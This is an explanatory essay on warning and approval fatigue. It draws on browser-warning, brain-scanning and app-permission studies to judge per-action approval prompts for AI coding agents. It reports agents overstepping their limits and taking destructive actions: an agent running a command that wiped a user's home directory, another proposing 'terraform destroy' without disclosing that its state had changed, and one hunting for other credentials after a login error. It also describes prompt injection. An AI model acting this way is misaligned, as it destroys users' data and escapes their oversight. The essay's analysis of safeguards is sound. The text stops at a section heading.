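# Warning Fatigue and Habituation as Evidence for the Design of AI Agent Approvals

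## What is warning fatigue, and why does it matter for AI agents?

Warning fatigue is a decline in how much people notice or obey warnings after repeated exposure. Researchers have studied it for decades in web browsers, cockpits, control rooms, operating systems and hospitals, where staff know it as alarm fatigue. A newer form, approval fatigue, affects people who work with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents request a person's permission before they act. If people stop examining these requests, the permission step protects them much less than it appears to.

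Take a developer who asks a coding agent to clean up an old repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The agent asks to list the files, and the developer approves. It asks to search for references to a test folder, to run the tests, to edit a configuration file, to run the tests again. The developer approves each time, since each request is about what anyone would expect from a cleanup. Some forty requests in, the agent asks to run this:

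`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command deletes every folder listed in it, without a confirmation prompt or a copy in the trash. The first three folders are leftovers from the project. The last item, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds documents, photographs, saved passwords and almost everything else.

That session is made up, but the command is real. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran it on a user's Mac in December 2025, and Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, published the agent's later diagnosis of the log. According to Docker, a company that sells isolated environments for running agents, the user had asked for a routine cleanup and could recover nothing. It is unclear from Docker's account whether the user saw a permission request first. Walker, another developer, admitted that the first half of the command looked good to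 him. A user of Cursor, a rival tool, did see a request, and wrote in a forum post entitled *System security failure* that they had accepted a command to delete the home directory by a slip of the finger, during a task that involved only checking which files were still in use.

Forty requests is also a realistic number. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that a single instruction to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of requests in Claude Code. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, mention hundreds per session.

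### What an approval prompt is for

An agent is a large language model connected to a set of tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a specific command or write to a specific file. Each call is one action. A program around the model, called the harness, executes the call with the user's privileges and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the task is done.

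The approval prompt comes between the call and its execution. The harness holds the action, displays it, and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts "runtime permission requests". Per-action approval means the harness shows such a prompt before every action, or every action in a broad class. Claude Code's original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required approval for every file write and shell command. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for its individual and team plans so that a separate AI model reviews most actions and allows or blocks them in the person's place. Other products still rely on people. Wang and colleagues found some form of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026.

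Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes four things that could go wrong without an approval prompt, drawing on an internal log of incidents. First, the agent may misread a request. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. Second, the agent may take too much initiative. One agent that ran into a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The third danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. The fourth is a model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

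Zhong and colleagues found the same dangers in 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. The model had pursued the wrong goal in 76 of the reports, exceeded the scope of its task in 50, and followed planted instructions in 21. These counts don't measure how often agents misbehave, because people post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were beyond recovery, which explains why harnesses ask for approval before an agent acts.

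Users are well placed to notice when an agent has misread their request, since only they know what they meant. Wang and colleagues base much of their case for human approval on this. The argument is weaker for planted instructions, because an attacker has every reason to make the resulting command look ordinary, and users' knowledge of their own intentions does little to help them spot it.

### Warnings, alarms, confirmations and consent requests

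Most of the older research concerns messages of a somewhat different sort, and the differences matter when one carries its findings over to agents.

A warning appears when a detector finds signs of danger, as when a browser cannot verify that a website is genuine. An alarm sounds when a monitored value, such as the oxygen level in a patient's blood, crosses a limit. A confirmation asks the user to verify their own command ("Delete 212 files?"). A consent request asks the user to let another party do something, such as a phone app accessing their location or a website storing cookies.

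The arrival of a warning or an alarm is itself evidence of danger, because something has singled out this case from the others. Confirmations and consent requests appear whenever an event of a certain class occurs, dangerous or not, so the reader has to decide without that evidence whether to be suspicious.

An agent's approval prompt takes the form of a consent request. It also resembles a confirmation prompt, because the action serves a task the user set, so the user presumably wants it. But unlike someone who knowingly presses "delete", the user of an agent did not choose the command and may be unable to read it.

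An approval prompt is a warning only if something has screened the actions first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that included both screened and unscreened prompts. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group had to decide on all 18. For another, a model screened the actions first and passed on only 10, including all 7 that overreached. Both groups saw the same descriptions on screen, but the appearance of a prompt was a good reason for suspicion only in the screened group.

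### Why someone might approve the wrong command

If the developer in the opening example approves the deletion, carelessness is probably a poor explanation, because someone who is careful with an agent's code may be less careful with its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. There are five better explanations, and calling them all "fatigue" tends to hide their differences.

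Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, when tired senses or muscles are not the cause. For example, after thirty-nine similar prompts, a developer barely notices the fortieth. Writers on computer security often use the word more loosely. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings in chatbots, uses it for declines in both attention and adherence, although a person can read a warning with full attention and still disregard it. If habituation is the problem, showing fewer prompts or varying how they look should help.

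In learned distrust, by contrast, the person reads the message but does not believe it, because earlier messages of that kind turned out to be false. The detector has to be right more often, since changing how the message looks will not fix the distrust.

Or the developer may be sensibly saving time. Reading forty commands closely takes several minutes and a lot of concentration. If harm is rare and mostly reversible, approving them unread could be the better choice, even though it will sometimes go badly. In this case nothing is wrong with the developer's attention, and training would only push them to spend time that the risk does not justify. The designer can make prompts quicker to judge, or reserve them for actions where a mistake would be serious.

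An overloaded person would examine the prompt if they had less else to do. They may be supervising other agents or trying to do their own work between interruptions. The remedy is to cut or reschedule the total demand on them, because improving the wording of any single prompt does little.

The last explanation is failure to understand, which can happen even when the person is paying attention. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data engineering courses and teaches Terraform, gave an example in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Terraform is a tool that creates and removes cloud servers according to a file listing what exists. That file was missing from a new laptop, so Claude Code began building duplicates of everything, and Grigorev told it to delete only the duplicates. Along the way, the agent unpacked an archive that put the real list into its working folder. It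 then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list, without mentioning that the list had changed. Grigorev thought this sensible and agreed, and the command deleted the live database and its backups. Amazon still held a hidden copy and restored it about a day later. Permission prompts were switched off for the session, but Grigorev did consider this proposal and accept it.

Zhong and colleagues describe the same gap in ordinary approval prompts. A command that builds a program looks harmless, but it may run a script hidden in one of the program's dependencies, and that script may read the user's login keys. Reading the command more carefully will not reveal this. The user needs to see the command's effects, or the system has to contain them.

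Each explanation predicts a different pattern. Habituation should grow with repetition and partly lift when the message changes its appearance. Distrust should follow the record of false alarms, and a run of true ones should repair it. Someone who is saving time will look harder when the stakes rise, and someone who is overloaded will look harder on a quiet day. A person who cannot tell what a command does will do as badly on the first prompt as on the hundredth. (The Cursor user's slip of the finger fits none of these neatly, though clicking "accept" all day can hardly have helped.)

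Data from real work seldom separate the explanations so cleanly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the same reviewers' early and late reviews of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the rate for human-written code fell. Reviewers put less effort into their comments, and submissions waited longer. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains these results better than a rational adjustment of trust. Their account combines two of the five explanations, habituation and overload, and overload alone could explain the longer waits.

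The reason users keep approving requests matters because some tools turn repeated approvals into a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. If it does, the standing permission is based on approvals the user gave while paying little attention.

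### Counting what gets through

An invented example helps explain a few terms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous, and a detector shows a warning for 80 of the 1,000.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shown, person stops | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Warning shown, person goes ahead | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| No warning shown | 2 | 918 | 920 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

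The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A false alarm is a warning given when there is no danger, and here there are 72. A miss is a dangerous case that draws no warning, and there are 2. The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that people bypass, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses. The detector and the person together stop 5 of the 10 dangerous cases, so their combined catch rate is 50%.

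Per-action approval has no detector and asks about every action, so the person sees all 1,000 prompts. A perfect reviewer refuses the 10 dangerous actions and approves 99% of the prompts, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Because these rates differ by only one percentage point, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped looking. This applies to the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents as a sign of reflexive clicking. Judging whether reviewers are effective requires the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions they refuse, and measuring it requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

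### The prediction

The older research seems to support the prediction that frequent per-action approval will fail as a safeguard for AI agents. Wang and colleagues say that it turns users into "OK-button machines". The prediction has two testable parts. When prompts are frequent and danger is rare, people will refuse too few of the dangerous actions to be a reliable safeguard. The share of dangerous actions they refuse will also fall as they see more prompts.

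Even a poor reviewer stops some harmful commands. Whether a reviewer stops too few depends on how many the alternatives would stop, such as an automated reviewer judging the same commands or the same person answering fewer prompts.

If people kept catching dangerous actions at a high rate through hundreds of prompts, while doing real work and with danger as rare as it is in practice, that would be strong evidence against the fatigue prediction. If the catch rate were low from the first prompt and never changed, the safeguard would still have failed, but a more likely cause than fatigue would be that people didn't understand the prompts. It would also count somewhat against the prediction if people saw fewer prompts and caught no more dangerous actions.

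Yan's experiment produced something like that last result. Participants who wrote their own standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided on every action, but they let more overreach through. Per-action approval blocked 59.6% of it. However, 7 of the 18 actions in the simulated day (39%) were overreach, and 18 prompts is a short session, so the experiment hardly tests the case of many prompts and rare danger. Anthropic, which has a competing product in its automated reviewer, came closer to testing that case in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The fall matches the prediction, but the rate was already very low at 17%, before repetition could have had much effect.

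## How often do people click through browser warnings?

Chrome and Firefox collect usage statistics from people who agree to share them, so researchers can count how users respond to tens of millions of real security warnings. That makes browsers a good first test of the fatigue prediction. The counts from 2013 contradicted a common belief among security experts that users ignore nearly all warnings. They also showed how much a click-through rate depends on things other than attention.

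### What the warnings announce

When someone opens an address that begins with `https`, the site's server sends a certificate, a digital document that names the site and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The browser checks the name, the dates and the signature, which must lead back, often through intermediate certificates, to an authority the browser already trusts. If a check fails, the browser stops and shows a full-page certificate warning, because someone on the network may be posing as the site to read or alter what the user sends. (Older papers call these SSL warnings, after an early encryption protocol.) Real attacks do trigger these warnings. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) mentions Syrians who saw them when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users.

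Both browsers show a malware or phishing warning when a site is on Safe Browsing, Google's list of sites that infect visitors' computers or trick people into giving up their passwords. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the list's false alarms as rare enough to ignore, so almost everyone who bypasses one of these warnings faces a real danger.

Certificate warnings are much less reliable. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) found that faults involving no attacker set off hundreds of millions of them a month in Chrome. They collected 361 million error reports from volunteers between April 2016 and March 2017 and traced nearly two-thirds to a cause. About half of those came from badly configured servers, and the rest from the user's device or network. On Windows, a third of all reports came from computers with the wrong time. Nearly all of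 these clocks were slow, so newly issued certificates seemed not yet valid. On Android, 36% of reports came from servers that had left out an intermediate certificate, which Windows and Mac computers would have fetched automatically.

Office filters, antivirus programs, and Wi-Fi login pages in hotels and airports caused some of the other warnings. One bug in Avast's antivirus software produced about 1.5 million warnings a week. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose faults generated the most reports, and Acer and colleagues worried that this trains people to click through warnings on important sites such as tax payment portals.

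An attacker who controls a connection can also block the error report, so this method cannot count real attacks. The share of certificate warnings that signal a real danger (their positive predictive value) is therefore unknown, but it is presumably tiny because so many of the warnings are spurious.

Designers disagree about the ideal click-through rate for certificate warnings. Some want the warning to turn people away even from harmless sites, because losing visitors pushes site owners to fix their certificates. Their ideal rate is 0%. Others want the warning to help people recognise a false alarm and continue, so their ideal rate for false alarms is 100%. There is no such disagreement about malware warnings, because bypassing one is almost always a mistake.

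### From the laboratory to the field

Until 2013, most of the evidence came from laboratories. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information online and interrupted them with certificate warnings. Among those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7, 90% clicked through the warning on their own bank's website. With Firefox 3, whose warning was harder to get past, 55% did. The rates were slightly higher on a university library's site, where every Internet Explorer user clicked through.

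People in a laboratory have reasons to click through warnings that they would not have at home. Akhawe and Felt report that when another team repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In an older experiment with a banking site, 53% of all participants bypassed the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

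Akhawe and Felt instead counted warnings that appeared during everyday browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. They recorded 25.4 million of them, with these click-through rates:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox certificate rate is the least reliable of the six because it rests on fewer than 11,000 warnings, all in pre-release versions of the browser. Akhawe and Felt had data on at least 100,000 warnings of every other kind. All six rates are now out of date, and Chrome replaced its certificate warning the next year. But the rates showed that people could heed a security warning most of the time, as they did for five of the six kinds.

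In both browsers, people bypassed certificate warnings three to five times as often as malware warnings. Certificate warnings are usually false, so people may have learned to distrust them. Or they may have sensibly decided that the warnings weren't worth their time, a choice the security researcher Cormac Herley has defended.

### Why Chrome's rate was twice as high

Neither explanation accounts for the 37-point gap between the browsers, because both were reporting the same kind of fault.

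Requiring more clicks may not do much to stop people from bypassing a warning. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet people bypassed Chrome's warnings more often. For certificate warnings, Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one, but about 85% of Firefox users who reached the third click went through with it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they have to.

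The warnings also looked different. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested how much this mattered by putting a copy of the Firefox warning into Chrome (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). Over ten days in August 2013, they recorded 130,754 responses to seven versions of the warning. Users clicked through Chrome's own warning 67.9% of the time and the Firefox copy 56.1% of the time, a difference of about 12 points. The copy lacked Firefox's final pop-up box, where 15% of users turned back, which could account for roughly another 8 points (15% of 56.1%). Design therefore explained between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

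The picture of a policeman did not explain why people clicked through the Firefox copy less often than Chrome's own warning. Removing it from the copy left the rate at 55.9%, and adding it to Chrome's warning raised that rate slightly, to 68.9%. Google's colours and buttons made no difference either. The copy required two clicks, but 98% of people who made the first also made the second, so the extra click explained little of the difference. By elimination, the researchers suspected the wording, the layout or the choice of default button.

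Part of the gap arose because Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that users could click through. Chrome came with stored security rules for certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, such as a list of "pinned" certificates to expect, and did not let anyone past a warning on those sites. Warnings that users could not bypass made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. Leaving them out removed from Chrome's figures many of the sites where people were probably most careful, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

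Click-through rates also depend on whether the browser remembers a user's decisions. By default, Firefox saved a decision to trust a faulty certificate and did not ask about it again, while Chrome at that time asked on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who comes across two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. Firefox shows one warning for each site and the user bypasses one of the two, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome shows one warning for the first site and nine for the second, and the user bypasses nine of the ten, a rate of 90%. The rates differ even though the user visits the same sites equally often and takes the same risks in both browsers.

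If the user visits the second site *n* times, Chrome's rate is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 100% as *n* grows, while Firefox's stays at 50%. Approval rates for AI agents have the same weakness. A coding agent that asks before every test run will show a higher approval rate than one that remembers the first approval, even if their users are equally careful.

Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to faulty sites, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect may also be partly behavioral, because Chrome users saw more warnings and may have paid less attention to each one. Differences between the two browsers' users probably explain only a few percentage points of the gap, because they would also have affected the malware and phishing warnings, where the gaps were much smaller.

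### Making the safe choice stand out

Google next redesigned its certificate warning completely. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues hoped above all that people would understand the new warning, or at least obey it if they didn't. They removed the technical terms, lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to below seventh, and titled the warning "Your connection is not private".

The new text hardly improved understanding. The team showed people mock warnings online and collected 7,537 answers to short questions. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking your email might let a hacker read your email, which is the correct answer, or infect your computer with malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% with the old text, but guessing would have scored 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if you ignored the warning on Bank of America's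 site. Only 18% picked bank statements, while 65% thought all the options were at risk, including the documents on their computer. People did realise that a warning was more likely to mean a real attack when they were banking than when they were watching films.

More people heeded Chrome's warning after it was redesigned. The team used what it called "opinionated design", visual cues that favour the safe choice. A bright blue button took the user away from the site, while the link for going ahead was plain grey text, hidden until the user clicked "Advanced". In a field experiment, people heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time. The rate was 32.1% with new text in the old design and 58.3% with the same text in the new design, so almost all of the gain came from the design. After Chrome released the new warning to everyone in August 2014, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61%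 a few months later.

Hiding the link added a click. An extra click had little effect in the earlier experiment with the copy of Firefox's warning, but here it came with a strong visual hint. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues think users assume that the browser advises against an option it hides.

The 62% is the share of all certificate warnings that people heeded, including false alarms. Google could not tell false alarms from real attacks, so nobody knows whether people got better at avoiding real attacks. Someone who opened the page in another browser instead would also count as having heeded the warning. The team watched Chrome's help forum for complaints from people who could not find the link, and saw none.

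If designers know which choice is safe, they can justifiably steer people towards it when those people don't understand a warning. Leaving a site after a certificate warning is usually a minor inconvenience. But an AI agent's approval prompt usually concerns something the user wants done, so steering people towards refusal would mostly delay their work.

### Habit or circumstances?

Akhawe and Felt saw some signs of fatigue in Chrome. The most common certificate error, an issuer that the browser did not trust, made up 56% of the warnings, and people bypassed it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and people bypassed those 57.4% of the time. People also clicked past the more common error faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate.

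Habituation could explain this, but so could surprise. An expired certificate often appears on a site that worked last week, while a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning every time, so its regular visitors expect it. Some people also seemed to be paying attention. When Firefox offered to remember an exception permanently, users unticked the box 21.3% of the time, apparently because they were still wary of the site.

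A better test would follow people as they see more warnings. In the 2014 experiment, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues found that repeated exposure to the copy of Firefox's warning did not change the click-through rate over ten days. Adherence to Chrome's redesigned warning also stayed steady, which is evidence against a quick decline. But most Chrome users saw one certificate warning a month or fewer, so they had little chance to form a habit. We can infer little from these results about a developer who answers dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

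People's existing opinion of a site strongly affected whether they bypassed a malware warning about it. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues examined 3.9 million of these warnings over four weeks in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014). People bypassed 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. The daily rate ranged from about 9% to 17% for new sites and from about 16% to 54% for familiar ones.

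The team also asked nearly 1,400 people online how they would react to a malware warning on YouTube or on an obscure blog. When asked about their own browsing, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. One participant said they used YouTube a lot and had "never gotten any malware". Many did not seem to realise that attackers can break into reputable sites and use them to spread malware.

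In these answers, people doubted the warning because they trusted the site. Earlier false alarms are a poor explanation, since malware warnings are almost never false. A developer who has watched an agent run forty sensible commands has a similar reason to doubt that the next one is dangerous, even if every earlier warning about the agent was correct.

Familiarity with a site did not always make people more likely to click through, though. In February 2013, attackers compromised an advertising network, and malware warnings appeared on popular sites including YouTube and ABC News. A few news outlets told readers to heed the warnings. Chrome's daily click-through rate for malware warnings fell from 15% to 8%, then returned to 15% once the warnings stopped appearing on those sites.

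In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment a real warning appeared, asking why they had heeded or ignored it. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that better warnings would have to clear up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

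This is good evidence that habituation isn't the main reason people click through modern browser warnings, though it can't rule habituation out. People who click by habit may not notice that they do, and may come up with a reason when surveyed. Brain-imaging and eye-tracking studies avoid this problem because they don't rely on what people say.

### How Chrome limits its warnings now

Chrome's newest warning is closer to an agent's approval prompt than any warning above, because it asks for permission before Chrome connects to a site. It covers sites whose addresses begin with `http` rather than `https`. These sites don't encrypt the connection, so anyone on the network can read or replace the page. For years, Chrome only labelled them "Not Secure" in the address bar. According to DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, people can overlook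 that label, and it appears only after the connection has put their data at risk.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced a year ahead that Chrome would ask users before opening unencrypted sites. Asking every time would have interrupted about one page visit in 50, so Chrome asks before the first visit to a site and does not ask again as long as the user keeps returning regularly. It skips private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because an attacker would need to be on the same local network to exploit them. The team also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and expected them to switch to encryption before the launch. Sites that had switched earlier had already removed most of the potential warnings, raising encrypted pages from 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020.

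Google tried the new setting on a small percentage of users before the launch. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Thompson and colleagues reported these numbers without a click-through rate, so we can tell that the warning is rare but not whether people heed it.

Google launched Chrome's warning about insecure websites as planned. It first turned the warning on in 2026 for the more than one billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing. In October, DeBlasio and colleagues announced that the warning was on by default for everyone. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google told users most of them were unlikely to see it.

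*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) is an apt title, since Chrome now asks about a whole class of sites, much as per-action approval covers a whole class of actions. But Chrome's warnings are much less frequent. The median user sees fewer than one a week, and would need more than nine months to see the forty prompts that the developer in the cleanup example saw in one session.

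When a browser remembers a user's decision to bypass a warning, the added risk depends on what it remembers. Firefox's old exceptions applied to one certificate on one site. An attacker posing as that site would have had to present a different certificate, which would have brought the warning back. An unencrypted site has no certificate, so Chrome can remember only the site's address. If an attacker later hijacks the connection to a site the user visits regularly, Chrome will not show the warning again. Standing permissions for AI agents involve a similar choice, since permission to run one exact command exposes the user to less risk than permission to run any command that begins with the same word.

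Google can hold back its own questions more easily than it can prevent false alarms about certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to any site that misses the deadline will get a full-page warning, even if nobody is attacking them. Something similar happened in early 2017, when Chrome dropped SHA-1, an outdated signature method. Acer and colleagues found that SHA-1 accounted for 9.4% of certificate error reports that February and March, and 2.7% by June.

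## What happens to attention when a warning repeats?

Chrome's certificate warnings appear far apart, which may explain why repetition had no visible effect on its users. A response that fades with repetition recovers after a rest. In laboratory experiments, where the gaps are much shorter, attention to repeated warnings fades within minutes. The harm to people's decisions is harder to establish, because several of the experiments that measured attention did not ask people to make a decision.

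### The rules of habituation

Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues note that biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. Habituation lets an animal ignore what is familiar and irrelevant and save its energy for what matters.

Thompson and Spencer listed nine properties of habituation in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* sets out for students. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some of the effects last for days or weeks. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, turned all ten into testable predictions about rewards. For example, an animal that works to switch on a light should lose interest sooner if the light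 comes on more often. Most of the properties also yield predictions about prompts:

| Property of habituation | Prediction about prompts |
|---|---|
| The response declines with repetition, fastest at first | The second prompt gets much less attention than the first; the fortieth gets hardly less than the thirty-ninth |
| It partly recovers after a rest | The first prompt of the morning gets more attention than the last one of the evening before |
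| After each round of repetition and rest, the decline is faster | Attention fades sooner on Friday than on Monday |
| Frequent stimuli speed up the decline | Forty prompts in an hour do more harm than forty in a month |
| Weak stimuli speed up the decline | People tune out a plain prompt sooner than a bright or noisy one |
| The decline spreads to similar stimuli | Routine prompts reduce attention to a rare, serious prompt that looks like them |
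| A strong, different stimulus revives the response to the old one, but less each time | A strange alert makes people read the next ordinary prompt, until they get used to strange alerts |

Unlike tiredness, habituation spreads only to similar stimuli. If a developer's eyes were tired, a prompt that looked completely new would get no more attention than the old ones.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains these properties with a theory about memory. The brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first exposure and automatically compares later stimuli with it. A match suppresses the response, and a mismatch restores it. The model fades as other memories do, so the response recovers after a break from the stimulus.

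At least one prediction about habituation has not held up for warnings. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports that Kim and Wogalter found a new warning design made people more alert, but their alertness dropped again when the old design came back. So an unusual alert may do little to make people pay attention to the ordinary prompts that follow it.

### Warnings in the brain scanner

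A functional MRI scanner tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in each part of the brain. When someone sees the same picture again, some regions respond more weakly, an effect neuroscientists call repetition suppression.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further with later ones. Ars Technica's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015) reported a "large overall drop" after 13 exposures.

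The team also designed a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. Of the 12 variations they tried, four held attention best: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggle as the warning appeared, and a zoom as it appeared. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a 2016 paper based on scans of 25 people, confirmed that the brain habituated less to these warnings than to ordinary ones.

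A single session cannot show whether attention recovers overnight, so *Tuning Out Security Warnings* followed 15 people for five days, scanning them at the same time each day and tracking their eye movements. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half kept changing in appearance. Each picture stayed on the screen for three seconds while the person rated how severe the warning was.

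On the first day, people's eyes made an average of 9.1 fixations, or pauses, per warning. By the fifth day the average had fallen 19%, to 7.35. Within a day, the count fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition, so the fourth showing got roughly 0.76 fewer than the first. Overnight, people regained 0.37, about half of that loss. The changing warnings lost fixations about a third more slowly within each day, but attention to them recovered no better overnight. The scans also showed a decline within and across days, with partial recovery between days. The evidence that this recovery shrank as the week went on was weak and mixed.

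On the fifth day, when people had already seen each warning 16 times, they still fixated on it for 2.1 of the available three seconds, compared with 2.3 on the first day. "Shutting down" is therefore too strong a description of these results. People may also look less at a familiar warning because they need fewer glances to recognise it, as they do with a familiar face. Vance and colleagues accept that someone could pay little attention to a warning and still obey it, because they recognise it and have already decided what to do. The people in the scanner had nothing to accept or refuse, so the experiment did not measure whether their decisions got worse.

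Some of the team's other experiments measured attention by mouse movements. In one, the researchers judged attention to a permission window by how far the cursor wandered on its way to the "Agree" button (Temple University, 2017). This measure presumably relies on the further assumption that a wandering cursor means the person is reading. But some people keep their hand still while they read, so their cursor would take the same straight path as that of someone who read nothing.

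In their 2017 paper on the five-day scans, Vance and colleagues concluded that habituation is an "obligatory neurobiological response" and not wilful carelessness. The scans support the idea that the decline is automatic, because it happened even though people's only task was to judge the warnings. But they don't show that people can't overcome it when they have a reason to.

### From attention to decisions

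Vance and colleagues tested how repeated warnings affect decisions by setting up an Android app store and having students download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions, and the researchers warned them that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them.

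The researchers knew which requests were dangerous, so they could measure how often participants caught them. They analysed data from 102 students, who saw an average of 71 warnings each. At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing rejected 76%. In the first group, each additional warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by only about 2.7%, but the effect accumulated over dozens of warnings.

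This is the best evidence from the older research that repetition lowers the catch rate. Two sessions like the repository cleanup would produce more than 71 prompts, and the students saw only about five a day, with nights and weekends to recover. They did recover somewhat, as the odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although this result only just passed a one-sided significance test. Dangerous requests were also far more common than they are for most developers, since 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. If habituation works as the table describes, a developer who sees the same number of prompts in one afternoon should do worse.

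Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned to distrust the warnings, as people do after false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had this experience and only one declined so steeply. That is a good argument that appearance mattered, and it accounts for the 21-point difference between the groups at the end. But the group whose warnings changed in design still lost 11 points, which could reflect distrust, boredom or some remaining habituation. Every student in that group also noticed the changes, and some may have been more careful because they suspected a test.

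The brain's response falls most at the second exposure, but the students' catch rate began at 87% and took weeks to fall, even though they saw several warnings a day. This timing is hard to reconcile with a simple link between brain activity and behaviour. Perhaps attention has to fade a long way before people overlook a permission they have just memorised, or perhaps the students' motivation was fading too. Vance and colleagues consider the two patterns similar enough for laboratory studies to stand in for real life, but they measured brain activity and decisions in different people, at very different rates of exposure.

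The students also differed a great deal from one another. The number of warnings, their design and the breaks between them explained about 10% of the variation in decisions. Including lasting differences between individual students raised the share explained to 35%.

### Forcing people to look

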